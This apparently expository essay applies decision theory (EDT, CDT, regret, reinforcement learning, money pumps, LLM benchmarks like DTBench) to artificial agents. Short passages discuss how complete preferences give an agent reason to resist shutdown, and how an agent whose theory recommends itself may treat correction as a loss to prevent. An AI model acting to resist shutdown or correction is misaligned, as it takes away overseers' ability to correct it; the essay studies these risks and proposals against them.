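In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist who hedges between EDT and CDT should act on EDT even if she is significantly more confident in CDT. Suppose 100 similar altruists each play the version with an extra $70 in M, and each is sure that they will all choose alike. Her choice is evidence about all 100 games, so EDT's margin for L rises from 10 to 1,000, but she affects only her own game, so CDT's margin for M is still 70. She should now take L if her confidence in EDT is above about 6.5%. This doesn't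 make EDT more likely to be true, and MacAskill's earlier paper uses uncertainty between the theories to argue for the causal approach.

Hedging doesn't avoid the impossibility results, because a rule that combines D and U is itself a decision theory. In Gallow's original game, the rule chooses a dominated option if c is above 12.5% and fails to maximise D if c is below that. It also has no obvious way to include a theory that treats the problem as a dilemma, since such a theory may not supply a score.

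The dispute between causalists and evidentialists also arises over how to hedge between their theories. In the online discussion *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, MacAskill notes that hedging can be done causally or evidentially. The two methods can disagree if the agent's choice is evidence about which theory is true. Suppose she is 10% confident in EDT and 10% confident that she will take L, but she trusts her own judgment enough that taking L would raise her confidence in EDT to 20%. If she hedges causally, using her present confidence, L scores 25.2 and M scores 27.2. If she hedges evidentially, using the confidence she would have on learning her choice, L scores 32.4 and M scores 27.3. She could hedge between these two methods, but she would then have to choose whether to do that causally or evidentially.

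A defender can say that hedging concerns a separate question, what to do when unsure which theory is correct, and that conditions like dominance apply only to the correct theory. But the main argument for dominance is that anyone who could see into the boxes would take M, and this applies equally to an agent who takes L to hedge.

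## Which conditions matter for artificial agents

Someone who designs an artificial agent has to settle in advance how it will choose in problems that nobody has described yet, whereas a person who is unsure which theory is right can hedge one problem at a time. Some conditions also become easier or harder to meet when the agent is a program, because people can copy it, simulate it, rewrite it and send it thousands of offers an hour.

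### Copies, simulations and random bits

Few people have ever faced a reliable predictor of their choices, but anyone with a copy of a program can predict what it will do by running the copy first. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that simulate the agent in this way and respond to what it would have done.

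Simulation can change which options dominance rules out. Suppose the predictor in Gallow's two-box game runs the program once, fills the boxes according to the result, and then lets a second run choose. Each run assigns probability ½ to being the first, and its goal is to maximize the money the second run ends up with. If it is the first run, taking L adds $100 to whatever the second run gets. If it is the second, taking L costs $10. U is therefore 45 higher for L than for M (½ × 100 − ½ × 10). CDT now recommends L, and the ban on dominated options doesn't apply because the program's choice may affect the prediction. The argument fails if the program can tell that it isn't the simulation.

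IIA matters more when someone else chooses the agent's options. CDT's recommendation in Fortunate Prediction depended on whether a duplicate box was available, so a seller could influence the choices of a program with that weakness by listing the same product twice. Dynamic consistency should be easier for software than for people, because software can store a plan and follow it without willpower.

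Randomising is also easier for artificial agents, and it provides the mixed options that make ratifiable choices available in cases like Death in Damascus. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, point out that to predict a program's random choices, an adversary would need to know its exact machine state and any hardware noise as well as its code. They still don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on unpredictable randomisation, since some agents may have no private source of randomness.

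### Three kinds of regret

Many programs learn by repeatedly facing similar problems, and machine learning has its own adequacy conditions for these programs. Let X_t be the option the agent chooses in round t, and K_t the state in that round.

- External regret compares the agent's earnings with those of the best single option in the same states. It is the largest value, over all options Y, of the sum over rounds of V(Y, K_t) − V(X_t, K_t).
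- Swap regret allows a different replacement for each option. If F is a rule that replaces every option with some option (possibly itself), swap regret is the largest value, over all such rules, of the sum of V(F(X_t), K_t) − V(X_t, K_t).
- Policy regret takes into account how the environment would have reacted. It is the most the agent would have earned by always choosing the same option, minus what it did earn.

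A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round falls to zero or below as the number of rounds grows. Suppose a program plays Death in Damascus 200 times and goes to each city 100 times. Death correctly predicts the city 90% of the time, so the program survives 20 times.

| | What the program might have done | Times it would have survived | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | Always go to Aleppo, with Death where he was | 100 | 80 |
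| Swap | Go to the other city each time, with Death where he was | 180 | 160 |
| Policy | Always go to Aleppo, with Death predicting it | 20 | 0 |

Swap regret is closely related to ratifiability. In the rounds where the program chooses Aleppo, Death's location follows the probabilities given that choice, so the average gain from switching to Damascus in those rounds estimates U_Aleppo(Damascus) − U_Aleppo(Aleppo). So if the environment is stable and a learner has no swap regret, every option it keeps choosing often is ratifiable.

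External regret favours M in Gallow's game, because a program that always takes L regrets $10 in every round. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a similar game in which minimising regret lowers the agent's reward. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses the first of two options. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. The agent's expected reward is 1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4, which rises with p and reaches 3/4 when it always chooses the first option. But its regret is p²/4, which also rises with p, so it minimises regret by always choosing the second option, which earns it only 1/4.

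Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object to external regret for a similar reason. External regret compares the agent's earnings with what other choices would have earned if the environment had still reacted to the choices the agent actually made. An algorithm can lower its regret by causing the environment to make every option equally bad.

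*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a learner with no policy regret must also have no external regret. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows that it needn't. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The learner's opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. In any round, the learner gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so its external regret for not always defecting equals the number of rounds in which it cooperates. To keep this regret low, it must defect in almost every round, which gives it about 1 a round. Always cooperating would have given it 2 a round, so its policy regret grows by about 1 a round.

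### A first move that nothing can undo

Policy regret looks like the better standard, but no learner can keep it low in every environment. Arora and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. Every learner has some option Y that it chooses in the first round with positive probability p. Consider an environment where the loss in the first round is 0. If the learner chose Y in that round, it incurs a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise, its loss is always 0.

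Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss is p(T − 1). If it had always chosen some other option, it would have lost nothing, so its policy regret is at least p(T − 1), which grows linearly with T. Its external regret is zero because every option has the same loss in each round.

Randomising the first move reduces p but can't make it zero for every option. With ten options, at least one has a probability of 1/10 or more, and the environment can punish that one. The learner also can't explore to find out which option is safe, since exploring triggers the punishment.

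The result changes if the environment reacts only to the last m choices. The learner can then repeat each choice for a block of rounds and treat the block's average as the outcome of a single choice. Earlier blocks affect only the first m rounds of a new block. If a standard algorithm has an external regret of √J over J rounds, the policy regret over T rounds with blocks of length b is at most b√(T/b) + Tm/b + b. For a million rounds, blocks of 100 and a memory of one round, this bound is 10,000 + 10,000 + 100, or about 0.02 a round.

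*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) assumes instead that the best value remains achievable after any finite series of actions. This assumption is reasonable for a program learning to play chess, but less so for one that can delete files or lose a customer's savings.

### What reinforcement learners settle on

A reinforcement learner adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study learners that estimate each option's reward, mostly choose the option with the highest estimate, and occasionally try the others. In their environments, rewards can depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions. For example, a driverless car that chose its driving style at random each day would learn that caution reduces accidents and makes trips only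 slightly longer. But other drivers cut in front of driverless cars once they know the cars are always cautious.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the final policy is ratifiable. If it were not, the learner's estimates would eventually favour a better option, and its policy would move towards that option.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows only the probability q that the agent takes one box. Taking one box pays 10q on average, and taking both pays 10q + 5. An agent that learns from its payoffs finds that taking both boxes is better by 5 whatever q is, so it can only settle on taking both. It then earns 5, although always taking one box would earn 10.

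The option a learner comes to choose in Gallow's game depends on what the predictor can see. If he foresees each actual choice, including the results of any randomising, L yields about 90 and M about 20, so the learner learns to take L. The same algorithm can therefore choose what CDT recommends in one version of the game and what EDT recommends in another, although nobody programmed it with either theory.

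If small changes in the policy have only small effects on rewards, a ratifiable policy always exists, by the same fixed-point theorem as for mixed options. But the learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, a learner that always strongly favours one option can't settle, because only an even mixture is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues simulated learners whose probability of choosing an option rises gradually with how good it looks. In an asymmetric version of the case, these learners usually found the ratifiable mixture if they reduced their exploration slowly enough.

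Such learners did much worse at a form of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the learner. In simulations, the learners kept cycling between the three moves, and Bell and colleagues conjecture that they never settle. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which scores (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3 on average. No policy does worse. Always playing rock scores 0, because the opponent then always plays rock too. This gives designers a strong reason not to treat ratifiability as a goal in itself.

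Designers could instead have the agent evaluate whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents for Newcomb-like problems. These agents compute each policy's lowest expected value over a set of probability distributions and choose the policy for which it is highest. Oesterheld and Conitzer's cautious buyer judges her options similarly.

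The source of the reward matters as well. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that wants a high score from an overseer, who calculates the expected value of the agent's action. The overseer's decision theory can then matter more than the agent's. Suppose an overseer who can't see into Gallow's boxes awards D, which is 90 points for L and 20 for M. A causal agent that wants points will take L, because taking L causes it to get more points.

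### Learning which promises to trust

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a rationality condition that refers only to rewards the agent actually receives. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two requirements:

1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
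2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it, and in those tests the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Such an agent can be built with an auction in which hypotheses bid for control of each choice. No hypothesis can bid more than its current wealth, and the winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that keep bidding more than they earn run out of wealth, but every hypothesis gets a small allowance so that it can eventually bid again.

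A simplified form of the Adversarial Offer shows what the requirements achieve. One option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. No deterministic agent can know the value of both options and choose the better one, because whichever it chooses, the other is worth more. But a hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct, so the agent can't go on estimating less than 0.5. Its estimates can't be too high on average either, so it must average at least 0.5 a round, which requires taking the first option nearly always.

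In general, if some option guarantees a certain reward and the agent can identify it efficiently, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average. It therefore stops losing money to traders whose offers it could refuse, and it learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. This is a better guarantee than low external regret, but it holds only in the long run and doesn't limit earlier losses. It also doesn't help after an irreversible mistake. If the first move reduces every later reward to zero, an agent can meet both requirements while earning nothing.

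Two agents of this kind can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas no-regret learners end up defecting. But they can also learn almost any other pattern that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, so a designer can't predict whether they will cooperate just from knowing that both meet the requirements.

### Will capable systems avoid exploitation?

Exploitation is a bigger threat to software than to a person because software can be copied. A causalist who buys one box in the Adversarial Offer loses 25 cents on average, so a million copies of a causalist program that each bought one box would lose about $250,000 in total.

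*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) argues against one reason for modelling advanced AI systems as expected utility maximisers. The reasoning is that capable systems will avoid exploitation, and that an agent can do so only by acting as if it maximised expected utility. Bales thinks that seeing why this argument fails helps us understand how to model such systems.

An artificial agent may not need to satisfy the axioms of expected utility to avoid sure losses, for at least two reasons. First, it only has to avoid being exploited by the traders it actually meets, and it may do this by refusing suspicious offers or asking a person. Second, an agent can violate the axioms and still avoid sure losses by sticking to a plan, as McClennen's resolute agent does. Even if agents did have to satisfy the axioms, that wouldn't tell us whether to expect evidential or causal decision theory, since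 both maximise a form of expected value.

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen question the axiom of completeness, which says that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences may instead have a gap, where it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. Suppose it prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. This is a gap because an agent that was indifferent between A and B would have to prefer B to A−.

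An agent with gaps in its preferences may be vulnerable to a money pump. It starts with A, swaps it for B, and then swaps B for A−. It had no objection to either trade, but it ends up with something worse than A. It can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A, it may keep B but may not accept A−. Petersen gives a formal rule of this kind and proves that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

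The rule makes the agent's choices depend on its past, so it violates separability, which Hammond's argument assumes. This is a minor problem for a program with a reliable record of its trades. But a trader could offer the first swap to one copy of the program and the second to another, so copies that share property would also have to share their records. Another worry is that a long history of refused options might leave the agent acting as if it had complete preferences, though Petersen argues that this effect is limited.

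Thornley wants to use gaps in an agent's preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between being shut down with three coins and running on with two, it must prefer running on with three to being shut down with three, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley's agent instead has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time.

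| | Early shutdown | No early shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 | 4 |
| Don't pay | 2 | 5 |

Not paying is better by one coin in each column, so the agent reasons that it should keep the coin. The moviegoer would make a serious mistake if she refused to pay the extortionist for the same reason, because her choice affects which column she ends up in. Thornley's agent can reason this way without error because it doesn't care which column it ends up in. The difficulty is training a system to have and keep these preferences.

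### How language models choose

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and other researchers published a dataset, now called DTBench, of questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, on which guessing scores 40%, and 130 about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box.

The attitude questions are harder to interpret. In an online comment, Emery Cooper sorted the 33 questions on which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Sixteen also depended on something other than the model's decision theory. One asked whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new agent will behave more like a causalist, and "no" counted as the CDT answer. Of the other 17, 13 were questions on which EDT and functional decision theory agree, so the model wasn't simply following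 functional decision theory instead.

The blog post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that the leading models take one box, smoke in the smoking lesion case and give heads a probability of 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Neither standard theory recommends both taking one box and smoking, unless an evidentialist accepts the tickle defence. Cooper found that Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking in a question with the same structure as one version of the smoking lesion case. Models may therefore answer famous puzzles differently from unfamiliar problems of the same kind. The post suggests that human raters may reward one-boxing because it sounds thoughtful and cooperative, though it also considers that the models may be right.

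Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how nine language models chose in a Prisoner's Dilemma instead of asking for their opinions. They told each model how similar its opponent was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers for each setting.

| Model | Cooperation as similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, always at 100% |
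| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to none |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The six models in the first row began to cooperate every time at a similarity between 60% and 80%. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff, with little about the joint benefit. Some treated the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice, and usually assumed that the opponent would otherwise defect. Under that assumption and with the payoffs given earlier, cooperating at similarity s has an expected payoff of 2s and defecting has a payoff of 1, so cooperating is better when s is above one half. If the opponent would otherwise make the opposite choice, cooperating is better only when s is above three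 quarters.

This looks like evidential reasoning, but other results suggest that some models were partly responding to a cue. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when Kundu and colleagues told them only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. None of the nine models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the exact rates may already be out of date. Kundu and colleagues also quote a 2026 Anthropic evaluation, which found that more capable models tended to have attitudes more favourable to EDT.

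Training could push models the other way. Suppose a developer has many copies of a model play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. However many copies cooperate, a defector earns 1 more on average than a cooperator. Training therefore favours defection, although a group of cooperators would earn twice as much as a group of defectors. A developer could unintentionally make a model behave more like a causalist in this way.

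### Which condition to put first

A designer who can't satisfy every condition might start with resistance to exploitation. Losses are easy to measure, they grow with the number of copies of the agent, and a designer can test for them without first deciding which answer to Newcomb's problem is right. But she can test only against the traders she thinks of, and an agent that refuses every offer would pass these tests.

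Self-recommendation matters more if the agent can change its own code, because the designer's choice of theory lasts only as long as the agent keeps it. An agent that follows CDT and expects to face new predictors has reason to replace it, so installing CDT doesn't ensure that the agent will keep using it. However, stability is dangerous if the designer has chosen badly, because an agent whose theory recommends itself may treat any attempt to correct that theory as a loss to prevent.

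Predictability arguably comes first, because a designer can't check the other conditions, such as whether an agent will lose money or rewrite itself, without some idea of what the agent will do. Predictability also helps a hostile trader, but private random bits can reduce this problem by letting the designer know how often the agent will choose each option without anyone knowing what it will choose next. Predictability therefore seems the best condition to start with for a designer who is unsure which decision theory is correct. Putting it first would count against learners that cycle endlessly in rock-paper-scissors, and against pairs of boundedly rational inductive agents unless the designer can find out which of many possible patterns they will settle into.
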